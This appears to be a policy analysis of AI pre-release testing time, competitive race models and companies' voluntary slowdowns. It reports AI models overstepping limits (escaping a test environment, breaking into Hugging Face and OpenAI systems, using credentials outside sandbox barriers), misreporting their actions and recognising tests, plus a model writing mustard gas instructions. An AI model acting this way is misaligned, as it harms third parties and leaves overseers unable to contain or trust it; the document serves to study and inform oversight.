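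That calculation holds only if the tests include the situation in which the model misbehaves. Anthropic's main audit used text conversations. In a small pilot study, it also let the model operate ordinary desktop programs, and the model put detailed instructions for making mustard gas into a spreadsheet. Anthropic found that some kinds of misuse were absent or much rarer in the text-only tests. It got similar results from Opus 4.5, which had already been on sale for over two months. More text conversations might never have revealed this weakness, because testers had to think of trying a spreadsheet.

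Speed can also weaken automated tests. Under time pressure, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to repair the software that was testing Opus 4.6. The company didn't consider this a significant risk with this model, but warned that its teams might come to accept code changes they don't fully understand. AI-written code causes the same shortage of reviewers elsewhere, but here the shortage affects tests meant to catch mistakes.

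Companies can fairly object to longer outside testing on one point. Charnock and colleagues note that a model may change a lot during the 20 days, so testers may end up describing a version that nobody releases. This happened with Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi reports that METR tested an early version that was better at AI research than the released one. That error was at least on the cautious side.

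The UK institute's work on Opus 4.6 suggests a reasonable compromise. The institute tested an early snapshot and later confirmed that its findings seemed to hold for the final model. A tester could spend a month on an early version and a few days on the final one, so the launch would wait only for those last few days of testing.

If outsiders test a model only after launch, their findings come too late to change the safeguards before anyone uses it, as eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out about Mythos 5.1. A limited launch is safer. In June 2026, OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, after the US government asked for time to evaluate it.

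### Whether public release is the right checkpoint

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that a model can be dangerous long before its release, so testing just before release can come too late. Someone can steal a powerful model before it goes on sale, an employee can misuse it, or the model can pursue goals that nobody intended while the company is still training it. Cars and toys, by contrast, mainly endanger the people who buy them, so testing them before sale makes sense. METR wants companies to test models for dangerous abilities before using them widely inside the company, at the latest.

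OpenAI deployed GPT-5 broadly among its own staff before the outside tests of the model had finished, according to the Future of Life Institute.

METR's warning came true in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a closed test environment with limited internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking abilities. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the breach on 21 July and asked METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI, to help assess the models' behaviour.

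The models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and copied four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's systems and read 956 stored secrets, such as keys and passwords. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests.

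The breach is strong evidence for METR's view, but it also complicates the demand for longer tests, because another month in the same environment would have given the models more time to escape. A company has to be able to contain a model before testing how well it can hack, and the 20-day benchmark doesn't cover containment.

Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks while it strengthened its defences. OpenAI also required GPT-6 Astra, which was not involved in the breach, to pass additional alignment tests before staff could use it, and then restricted the model's use for an initial period.

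These measures did not end the problem. On 20 September, another OpenAI model, which was supposed to be offline, got around its restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. That is a long time for an agent like this to stay online, given that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest break-in to the UK institute's network took a little over five hours.

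Anthropic now tests for escapes directly, in more than 1,800 scenarios with deliberately weakened barriers. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the barrier in 39% of them, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%, or more than 50 scenarios. Suspicion of being tested also appeared in Mythos 5.2's outputs more often than in those of almost any other recent Claude model, so it may behave differently outside the tests.

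Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, concludes that outside testing should move into the training period, because a capable, misaligned model "will cause harm during training or internal evals already". This would also help with the shortage of time, since testers who had followed a model for months could build their tests in advance and have less to do in the final week.

Testing during training has its own problems. Anthropic found that different snapshots of Opus 4.6 were strongest in different areas, so a single early test could miss the most dangerous snapshot. Testers would also see more of a company's secrets, and they might work for its competitors too.

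A final check before release would still be needed. METR says this testing is probably necessary and can prevent many harms, such as outsiders using a model for cybercrime. A late result can also change a company's plans, as when OpenAI dropped its October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. But a company that releases a model every few weeks is training the next one nearly all the time. Outsiders who wanted to test during training would therefore need almost permanent access, which is one argument for embedding evaluators in AI companies.

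## Why competition may push developers to cut security, and how strong the argument is

Most AI companies could give outside testers an extra month if they wanted to. The usual explanation for why they don't is competition, and the argument runs like this:

1. Being first to release a product brings customers and money that are hard for later companies to win back.
2. Security work costs time.
3. Buyers can't tell a secure product from an insecure one, so they won't pay extra for security.
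4. When security fails, people other than the developer bear much of the harm.
5. So a careful developer loses ground to careless ones, and has to copy them or fall behind.

Competition may push developers to cut security even if none of them is reckless. Every developer might prefer a slower and safer race, yet each one does better by hurrying, given what it expects the others to do. Economists call this a collective action problem.

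Many experts worry about competition in AI development. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks from AI. Racing between developers or states scored 3.49 out of 5 for severity, tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest score. On average, the experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, such as more than a million deaths. These ratings are opinions about something hard to measure. In *Unmitigated?* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues read public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies and found almost none that acknowledged this risk, though the sample excluded several leading AI developers because they weren't listed on a stock exchange.

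### Why insecure software sells

Most of the argument predates today's AI, and the security engineer Ross Anderson made much of it in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001). People want the software that their colleagues and suppliers already use, so the company that gets big first tends to stay big. In such a market, a company does well to ship early with weak security and improve security later, once customers are locked in. Anderson also compared security to the used-car market, where buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one will pay only an average price, which drives the good cars off the market.

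*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) models software companies that can patch a product after release. Writing a patch costs about the same whether a thousand customers install it or ten million, so the bigger the market, the more profitable it is to release a product with bugs and repair it afterwards. Carmakers can't do this as cheaply, because they pay for every car they recall. But in the same model, a monopolist releases its software later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society, because users gain from having the software sooner. This result fits the race argument badly. However, it holds for bugs that a patch can fully repair, and is much less reassuring about a stolen database or prompt injection.

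*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, applied similar reasoning to AI companies. Buyers of a complex AI system are a bit like airline passengers, who cannot check the software that flies the plane. Many of the people an AI system can hurt never bought it, such as a defendant given the wrong score by a court's risk-scoring tool. And a very large accident could cost more than the company and its insurer can pay, so the threat of being sued stops deterring the worst harms.

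Askell and colleagues also asked why drug companies, which gain a lot from reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety. They think the most likely reason is that regulation, lawsuits and customers penalize those companies for their failures. If that's right, competition alone isn't enough to make products unsafe, and the argument applies mainly to industries where companies face little penalty for failures.

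### A simple model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the argument mathematically. In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins.

The winner's AI then works with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everybody. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each of the others, where *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival winning. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

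Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by *d*. If the leader picks safety *s*, the follower has two options:

- It can let the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability *s*, so this is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the follower.
- It can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. It then wins, and succeeds with a probability of about *s* − *d*.

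Overtaking pays when *s* − *d* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*. The leader therefore can't afford to be safer than *d*/*e*, and has no reason to be less safe, so it chooses

*s* = min(1, *d*/*e*).

Suppose *d* is 0.2, *e* is 1, and the leader starts with a safety level of 0.6. The follower can win by dropping to just under 0.4, and a nearly 40% chance of success is better than nothing. The leader then cuts its safety to get back in front, and the follower cuts again. This continues until the follower has no precautions left and the leader is at 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If *e* is only 0.5, they stop when the leader is at 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

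The more capable team wins whatever happens. All the cutting achieves is to make its victory more dangerous.

The number *d* can be read as a company's lead, which limits the precautions it can take without falling behind. Complete safety means giving up one unit of capability, so a lead of 0.2 allows a fifth of full precautions. If better tools halved that sacrifice, the same lead would allow two fifths, and the chance of disaster would fall from 80% to 60%. Automated checks that sacrifice little capability therefore help even a company that cares only about winning.

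### What the teams know, and how many there are

Armstrong and colleagues then drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, capability matters a lot compared with what a team can gain by taking shortcuts. They compared three cases. The table gives the chance of disaster in each, calculated from their formulas for two teams with *e* = 1 and μ = 2.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster |
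|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% |

Knowledge makes this race more dangerous. Teams that know the race is close have a strong reason to cut safety, while a team that knows nothing has to choose one safety level for both close and easy races. Full ignorance is always the safest of the three cases, but which of the other two is safer can change when enmity and μ are both low.

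Adding teams usually raises the chance of disaster. If all teams know each other's capabilities, and *e* and μ are both 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance from 67% to 83%. But adding teams can lower the chance when each team knows only its own capability. With *e* = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers it from 3% to about 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak.

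The result about knowledge does not justify secrecy. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, which models races between states, states compete less when they discover they are far apart and more when they discover they are close. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the reverse of the 2013 result. In their model, two firms keep adjusting their speed as they watch each other. If a firm can hide its progress until it deploys, it can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts, so breaking an informal truce becomes more tempting. AI companies watch each other and release new models constantly, so this model seems closer to their situation than a race in which everyone chooses once.

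The 2013 model also leaves out customers, courts and regulators, and assumes that the first AI decides the outcome. Its biggest problem for security is the assumption that a disaster hurts every team equally. That might be true of a catastrophe, but an ordinary data breach mainly hurts one company and its users, and rivals may even gain some of its customers.

### Do rivals always race?

Results from newer models are more mixed. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety knowledge grows at a steady rate, and both firms face a growing risk of losing everything if the more advanced firm gets too far ahead of that knowledge. When that risk is low, racing is the only stable pattern of the simple kind they mainly study, in which each firm responds only to the current situation. When it is high, both firms hold back without a government requiring it. At risk levels in between, either pattern can last,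 so the outcome depends heavily on what each firm expects the other to do.

This is reassuring about catastrophic risks, provided companies believe those risks are real. It is less reassuring about password theft, which doesn't threaten to put the whole industry out of business and so looks more like the low-risk case.

Competition can also make companies too slow. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each deploy an AI product now or test it privately and deploy later. Deployment shows everybody whether the product is safe. A strong first-mover advantage can push both firms to deploy too early. But if private testing isn't very informative and the two products are similar, each firm may prefer to wait and learn from the other's deployment. The paper also describes a race driven by fear of missing out, in which each firm would wait if it expected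 the other to.

The number of firms matters in most of these models. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) found that above a critical number of competitors, firms keep racing towards human-level AI even though they expect to be worse off if they reach it. Each firm would suffer from a catastrophe even if a rival caused it, so it may as well try to win. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* suggests that this might explain why some AI executives publicly warn about the technology while spending billions on it.

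Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the different motives for hurrying. In the model, three labs compete for a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any of them would ruin all three. Gan asks how much an extra month of delay would have to reduce the danger before the labs accepted it. The reduction is measured in points of cumulative hazard, which for small values are roughly percentage points of probability.

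- If one rule bound all three labs, they would accept the month for 0.25 points, which is the cost of getting their profits later.
- If each lab chose separately, it would ignore the losses it might cause the other two, and would want 0.75 points.
- If the labs were also competing for the prize, each would want 8.3 points.

The racing labs get through the most dangerous stretch of development in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, while labs under the common rule take 69 months with a 6% chance.

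The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan adjusted the pull of the prize until the labs in the model raced that fast. The model can therefore show how strong the pull would have to be to produce that pace, but not whether real labs feel it.

Another of its results is still useful. If every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. It would fall further if the labs didn't respond to the lower danger by raising the share they spend on research from 50% to 75%.

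The models differ on how rivals respond when one company slows down alone. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors expect rivals to slow down too, if the company's promise to slow down is convincing. In Gan's model, small acts of restraint lead rivals to slow down only if the prize is large enough. With three labs, it has to be worth more than three times what each lab would keep without winning it. If the prize is smaller, rivals speed up.

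Some researchers doubt that racing is in a country's own interest. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race too, and probably overestimates what it would gain by winning. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that rival countries could agree to a moratorium on superintelligence purely out of self-interest. A country that expects to survive losing a safe race has less reason to gamble than one that expects to be crushed, so the degree of enmity matters here too.

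### What people do when they race

All of this is theory, and there is little data to test it. The best real-world test comes from biology, where scientists who work out the structures of proteins and other large molecules deposit them in a shared database that gives each structure objective quality scores. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, found that more promising projects attracted more competition, were finished faster and produced lower-quality structures. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depend less on publishing first, as one would expect if competition caused it. Hill and Stein estimate the cost of improving the poor structures at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971.

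The losers of these races don't lose much. In *Scooped!* (2023), Hill and Stein estimated that a team whose rival publishes first is only 2.6% less likely to publish its own work, though it also gets less attention. So people will cut quality even when finishing second is not much worse than winning, and the race argument doesn't depend on the winner taking everything.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also offers evidence, from a laboratory game. People repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and each unsafe choice added to their own risk of a setback. Players who had fallen behind chose unsafe development more often, and players also reacted to their rival's last move. Appetite for risk alone didn't explain the results. The incentives in this kind of game are harsh. In the version that researchers gave to AI models for *Humans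 Are More Diverse* (2026), unsafe development pays better in every round whatever the rival does, but a setback at the end wipes out all the player's winnings. The AI models played more extreme strategies than people did.

A game played for small stakes is weak evidence about how a company with thousands of employees and a legal department behaves. Still, it suggests watching the company in third place at least as closely as the leader.

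### How well the premises hold up

Choi and colleagues list several reasons why being first may give an AI developer an advantage. Early products collect data from their users, better models help to build the next model, and customers who have set up an assistant to suit them don't want to start again. But many late entrants have overtaken earlier rivals. Google's search engine came years after its first competitors, and Chrome arrived in 2008, when Internet Explorer and Firefox had most of the market. A latecomer can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Askell and colleagues note that some researchers think these advantages usually outweigh those of going first, and say that their own paper examines the more pessimistic possibility.

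The length of a company's lead also matters. Many arguments about racing assume an enormous prize for the winner and then apply that assumption to a delay of a few weeks. In Gan's model, which builds in a strong incentive to race, a lab one month ahead of two equal rivals has about a 35% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33.3% if all three are level. An extra month of testing would rarely decide who leads the industry, though it could easily decide who gets that month's headlines, which managers may care about more than they should.

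**Security work takes time.** Outside testing of a finished model does, but automated checks take very little. A company can also lose more time by skipping the work than by doing it, as Microsoft found with Recall. But it loses that time only if somebody finds the flaw. If nobody does, a manager who skipped a three-week review appears to have done well by releasing sooner.

**Most consumers can't see how secure a product is.** Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) add in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* that the harm from computer failures often feels vague even to the victims, so there is little public demand for improvement. Many large organisations, however, ask for independent security audits before they buy, and Mozilla created its slow-release edition of Firefox for them. Outside researchers also make some flaws public, as Wiz did with Moltbook. But an audit mostly shows that a company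 follows its procedures. Buyers currently can't look up how likely different AI agents are to obey a hidden instruction, at least not in figures that would remain accurate against a determined attacker.

**Other people bear much of the harm from bad security**, but the developer can be harmed too. OpenAI's escaped models, for example, broke into the company's own systems as well as Hugging Face's. Bad security can also damage a company's reputation, although Askell and colleagues cite evidence that the link between safety failures and reputation is complicated.

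The law can change who pays for fraud, and Anderson's best example was cash machines. American banks had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could show the customer was wrong, while British customers had to prove the bank wrong, which was nearly impossible. British banks grew careless and suffered more fraud, even though they spent more on security. The comparison is old and other differences between the countries may have mattered, but it suggests that making the right party pay can improve security without raising its cost.

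Choi and colleagues show why making AI developers pay for all the harm they cause could discourage too many releases. Suppose that for every dollar of profit an AI product makes, its users get three dollars of benefit that the company does not collect. If the company had to pay for all the harm while collecting only a quarter of the benefit, it would hold back products that are worth releasing. A single company's incentives balance when it also pays for a quarter of the harm. When two companies compete, even the right level of liability may not be enough, because each still gains by releasing first.

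Competition is a weak explanation for why companies leave databases open or skip automated scans. Preventing these lapses takes little effort, and Moltbook wouldn't have fallen behind its competitors by doing so. Competition is a much stronger explanation for cutting slow work on a finished model, such as outside testing, when the worst harm would fall on strangers and customers can't tell whether the work was done. Even then, the evidence supports only the claim that companies face steady pressure to cut such work, not that they have no choice.

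### How the security community learned to slow down

Specialists in computer security and cryptography have resisted this kind of pressure with some success. Hall and colleagues describe how these specialists used to build and deploy systems quickly with too little scrutiny, and some of the resulting flaws had serious consequences. Over the following decades, they began to spell out what each system had to protect against, test it at length before relying on it, and plan for the failures that would happen anyway. They also came to regard any system that hadn't been through this process as unreliable. Hall and colleagues call the result a "gradual, costly collective agreement" that the delays are worth it.

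Cryptography is the best example of the new habits. The US standards agency NIST chooses new encryption methods through competitions that last several rounds. Entrants have to publish their designs in full, and anyone may try to break them. Researchers broke SIKE, a leading candidate for resisting quantum computers, before millions of people could come to depend on it.

The agreement came too late for some users because warnings alone didn't produce it. Organisations including Netflix and AOL once published data about their users with the names removed, believing that this made it anonymous, although experts had doubted such methods for years. Practice changed only after researchers showed that they could identify some of the people, and by then nobody could take the data back.

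This history counts against the race argument's premise that buyers reward speed. Cryptographers now consider an untested design a bad product, so its inventor gains nothing by rushing it out. Hall and colleagues also say that taking time promotes innovation, but they support this with the community's experience rather than measurements.

The change was also slow and incomplete. CISA still saw a need for its security-by-design campaign in 2023, so the new norms seem to have taken hold much better among specialists than among companies that sell to the public. Hall and colleagues acknowledge that computer security never faced a pace like AI's.

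The norms also depended on outside researchers who could examine a system and say publicly that it was broken. Software companies used to threaten these researchers with lawsuits, and sometimes still do. Many AI companies' terms of service now forbid or discourage this kind of research. A company that wanted rushed models to get a bad reputation, which would relieve some of the pressure on it to rush, could start by allowing this research in its terms.

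## What happened when companies slowed down on their own

AI companies have several times delayed, withheld or weakened a model when no law required it. The table lists the main cases and the reasons the companies gave.

| What the company did | Length | Stated reason | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withheld its first Claude, 2022 | Until March 2023 | More safety testing, and fear of starting a race | Probably billions of dollars |
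| Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos from the public, 2026 | February to June | Its skill at hacking | Part of a lead of several months |
| OpenAI paused work on its most capable models, September 2026 | Unclear | A model had got around its restrictions | Some competitive cost, with no figure |
| OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | About seven weeks until GPT-6.2 Astra | It overstepped its instructions and misreported its actions | A launch planned for October |
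| Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, October 2026 | No known delay | Misuse | 9.5 points on a hacking test |
| Anthropic delayed training its next model, November 2026 | At least six weeks | Higher standards of security and alignment | Not yet known |
| Anthropic paused general release of new frontier models, 2026 | Until its misuse filters improve | Misuse | Not yet known |
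| Anthropic stopped using new models at once to build better ones, 2026 | 14 days per model | To keep AI from speeding up its own development too quickly | Not yet known |

### Two models that Anthropic kept back

Anthropic finished training its first chatbot in the summer of 2022, when it had about 50 employees. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, chose to keep testing it internally rather than release it. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the race Amodei had hoped to avoid began anyway. TIME judged in a 2024 profile that the decision had probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei suspected he had made the right choice but called it "not totally clear-cut".

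The delay gave Anthropic some months of testing and a good reputation. Many people in AI safety took it as a sign that the company put safety ahead of money, and by 2024 the company had raised more than $7 billion. Some investors and staff may have come because of that reputation, so the delay probably hurt Anthropic less than the lost head start suggests. The delay changed little for everyone else, because a rival had a similar product nearly ready.

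By April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos had found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser, according to thezvi in *AI #163*. Anthropic delayed wider release and gave the model to cybersecurity companies first so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, quotes Amodei's later estimate that the wait probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

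Defenders with enough staff could use those months. Volunteers who maintain open-source software mostly couldn't, because they were already getting more reports than they could handle. An unauthorised group got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, even though the company was keeping the model off the market.

### The GPT-6.1 Astra that nobody could buy

OpenAI was releasing models very quickly in September 2026. It launched GPT-6 Astra early in the month and two smaller models, Sol and Luna, about three weeks later (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October, but OpenAI cancelled it on 28 September, the day before its developer conference.

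Safety tests had shown that GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes carried on with a task without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and gave false accounts of what it had done. It had also become less likely to give up on hard tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that it was difficult to keep an agent within its limits while letting it push through obstacles, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. It may be hard to prevent the overstepping without also reducing the persistence that customers pay for.

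Rivals kept releasing models. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 six days earlier, and it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, two to six weeks later than planned, depending on which day in October it had intended to launch.

OpenAI said it would use the time to find out why the model had got worse and to keep refining it. The release of GPT-6.2 Astra shows that OpenAI was satisfied with the result. The release is weaker evidence that the fault is gone, because thezvi suspects that the new model recognised some of its tests.

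Still, this is the best evidence in the table that a company can give up a launch even when doing so helps its competitors. But the commercial pressure to launch was lower than it looks. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, notes that OpenAI was already under scrutiny because an experimental model had accessed an Australian health database. An agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work would also have annoyed paying customers within days. Companies find it harder to hold back a product whose faults harm only people who aren't their customers.

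### Pauses after something went wrong

OpenAI has also stopped work on models it was still training. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the Hugging Face breach in July had forced it to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety. Mint reports that after another model reached the internet on 20 September, OpenAI stopped training, testing and tool use for its most powerful models until it had added precautions.

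OpenAI later said that the September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it often makes such decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards (summarised in Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*). OpenAI did not say how large the disadvantage was.

Security by design would put precautions in place before the escape. But a pause after a public incident is at least credible, because everyone can see why the company needed it.

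### Moonshot's weaker hacker

The Chinese company Moonshot chose to leave cyberattack material out of the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model scored 33%, so Kimi K3.1 Pro kept about five sixths of the improvement it would otherwise have made, and an attacker choosing between Moonshot's models would still want the new one.

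Moonshot published the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, on 4 November. Outsiders can now test the model, but they can't check how the unfiltered version would have scored. They can also train the model further, so someone with a collection of cyberattack material could put back some of what Moonshot left out.

The sacrifice doesn't seem to have hurt Moonshot's standing. In early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the models with downloadable weights on one widely used index, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). There is no sign yet that rivals have copied the idea.

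### Anthropic's delay in late 2026

Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a huge amount of data. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presents the delay and the company's other measures as first steps towards rules he wants for the whole industry. He says no incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if security and alignment aren't good enough by January.

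Anthropic says it has used the time to move dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees are following them. It also says it has fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems and now trains sensitive models on isolated computers to make the weights harder to steal (UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026)). The count doesn't show how serious the flaws were, but security by design calls for this kind of work, and Anthropic is doing it before the model exists.

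Outsiders have to trust the company's dates. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause.

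A better reason to believe Anthropic's account is that the company had already told investors in its share prospectus, on 26 October, that it was delaying a pretraining run by more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so even Tech Trenches accepts that something changed. OpenAI's September pause is equally hard for outsiders to check and deserves the same mix of belief and caution.

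The cost is also hard to see. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, the Associated Press reported on WPXI's website. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise can't be credited to the essay, but investors evidently weren't alarmed. In September, Karpf (2026) had objected in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was worried enough to call for a slower industry but not enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. The sale went ahead on 19 November, ten days after the release of Fable 5.2.

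Pausing general release could cost Anthropic more, because it can't sell the models it holds back. So far the pause has cost little, since the company had released new models only three weeks before Amodei's essay. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* reports that the company has also postponed the full internal use of one frontier model. This matters because a model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company can use it.

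The 14-day wait applies to research that makes future models more capable, but not to work on safety, alignment and security. Anthropic itself decides which research is exempt, which can be difficult because a better way of training a model to follow instructions might improve both capability and safety. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and recommends a much longer one for the industry. UNN attributes the difference to investors who want new models quickly.

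### How six weeks can become three days

The AI Futures Project estimates that the pretraining delay will postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026) adds in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that this is probably a slight underestimate.

The number is so small because research continues during the delay. Anthropic's staff can still run smaller experiments, improve existing models and look for better training methods. When pretraining starts in January, they can use what they have learned since November. The next model may reach customers six weeks late, but it may also be better than the one they would have got on time.

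The company mainly loses the help that the new model would have given its researchers. If the model would make them 6% faster and it arrives 42 days late, they lose 6% of 42 days, or about two and a half days of progress. The 6% is a made-up figure for illustration, and the AI Futures Project's own model is more elaborate.

The same reasoning explains why a 14-day wait can matter more than a one-time six-week delay. The wait applies to every new frontier model and keeps the best tool from the people who would use it to build the next one. If a new model doubled the speed of research, two weeks without it would mean losing a week of work at the new speed, and the following model would bring another loss. Lifland estimates that keeping up the wait while AI takes over AI research would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar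 work by about four.

These are medians from a model of events that nobody has seen, and the AI Futures Project favours a far longer pause. But it is hard to dispute that continuing research will make up for some of the delay. Amodei concedes this, though he says it will by no means make up for all of it. The AI Futures Project's figure implies that it makes up for about 95%, at least for dangerous capabilities.

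Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. His point is fair about sales and prestige but less convincing about slowing AI down. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. If the central estimate is right, returning to the earlier pace would mean giving up about six months of progress a year.

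A delay can improve security without slowing capabilities much. A thief who would have copied the weights in December may fail in February because Anthropic has since repaired its systems. The two or three days measure only how much later the danger arrives and leave out how well prepared the company will be by then.

### What companies have promised about stopping

Many AI companies have published policies that say when they would stop. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, calls these promises "if-then commitments". If a model reaches a certain level of danger, then the company must have certain protections in place before it continues. He compares them to an early version of a product, which a company tries out and revises as it finds faults.

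*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR's comparison of twelve companies' policies, found conditions for halting deployment in nine of them and conditions for halting development in eight. Naver, Amazon and xAI had conditions only for halting deployment. OpenAI's policy requires adequate safeguards before release for a model with "High" capabilities, and even during development for one with "Critical" capabilities. OpenAI said on 3 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking.

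The policies are an imperfect guide to what companies do. The 2025 version of OpenAI's policy tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra even though the model's published faults, overstepping and dishonesty, fit none of those categories well. A company can be more careful than its policy requires, but outsiders can't count on that happening again.

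The policies also allow for less careful rivals. In its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises to confirm first that the risks have changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Under a similar clause in its 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. It would also acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act.

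Anthropic went further in version 3 of its policy, from February 2026. It separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and dropped its promise to stop regardless of what rivals did. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. OpenAI's most recent statement on the subject, *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, calls for shared standards and doesn't announce a new pause.

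The case for these clauses is reasonable, but every company can believe it applies to itself. If a company thinks AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if it stays in front, and a 60% chance if a rival takes over, then by its own estimate, stopping alone makes the world more dangerous. Two companies with such clauses could each point to the other's weaker safeguards and lower their own, much as the teams do in the race model. OpenAI's requirement to announce the change would at least let outsiders see it happen.

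Anthropic had earlier pledged to slow down only if every rival did too, which Tech Trenches called "a pledge that never has to be kept". The November delay is an improvement on that pledge because Anthropic didn't wait for anyone else. Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely, but he doesn't name a test result that would convince him of that.

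### Whether good practice spreads

Amodei's reason for staying in the race is what he calls a "race to the top". In it, a company shows that a careful practice is possible, and rivals copy it because they want the same employees and customers. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes the aim as getting AI companies to compete on safety.

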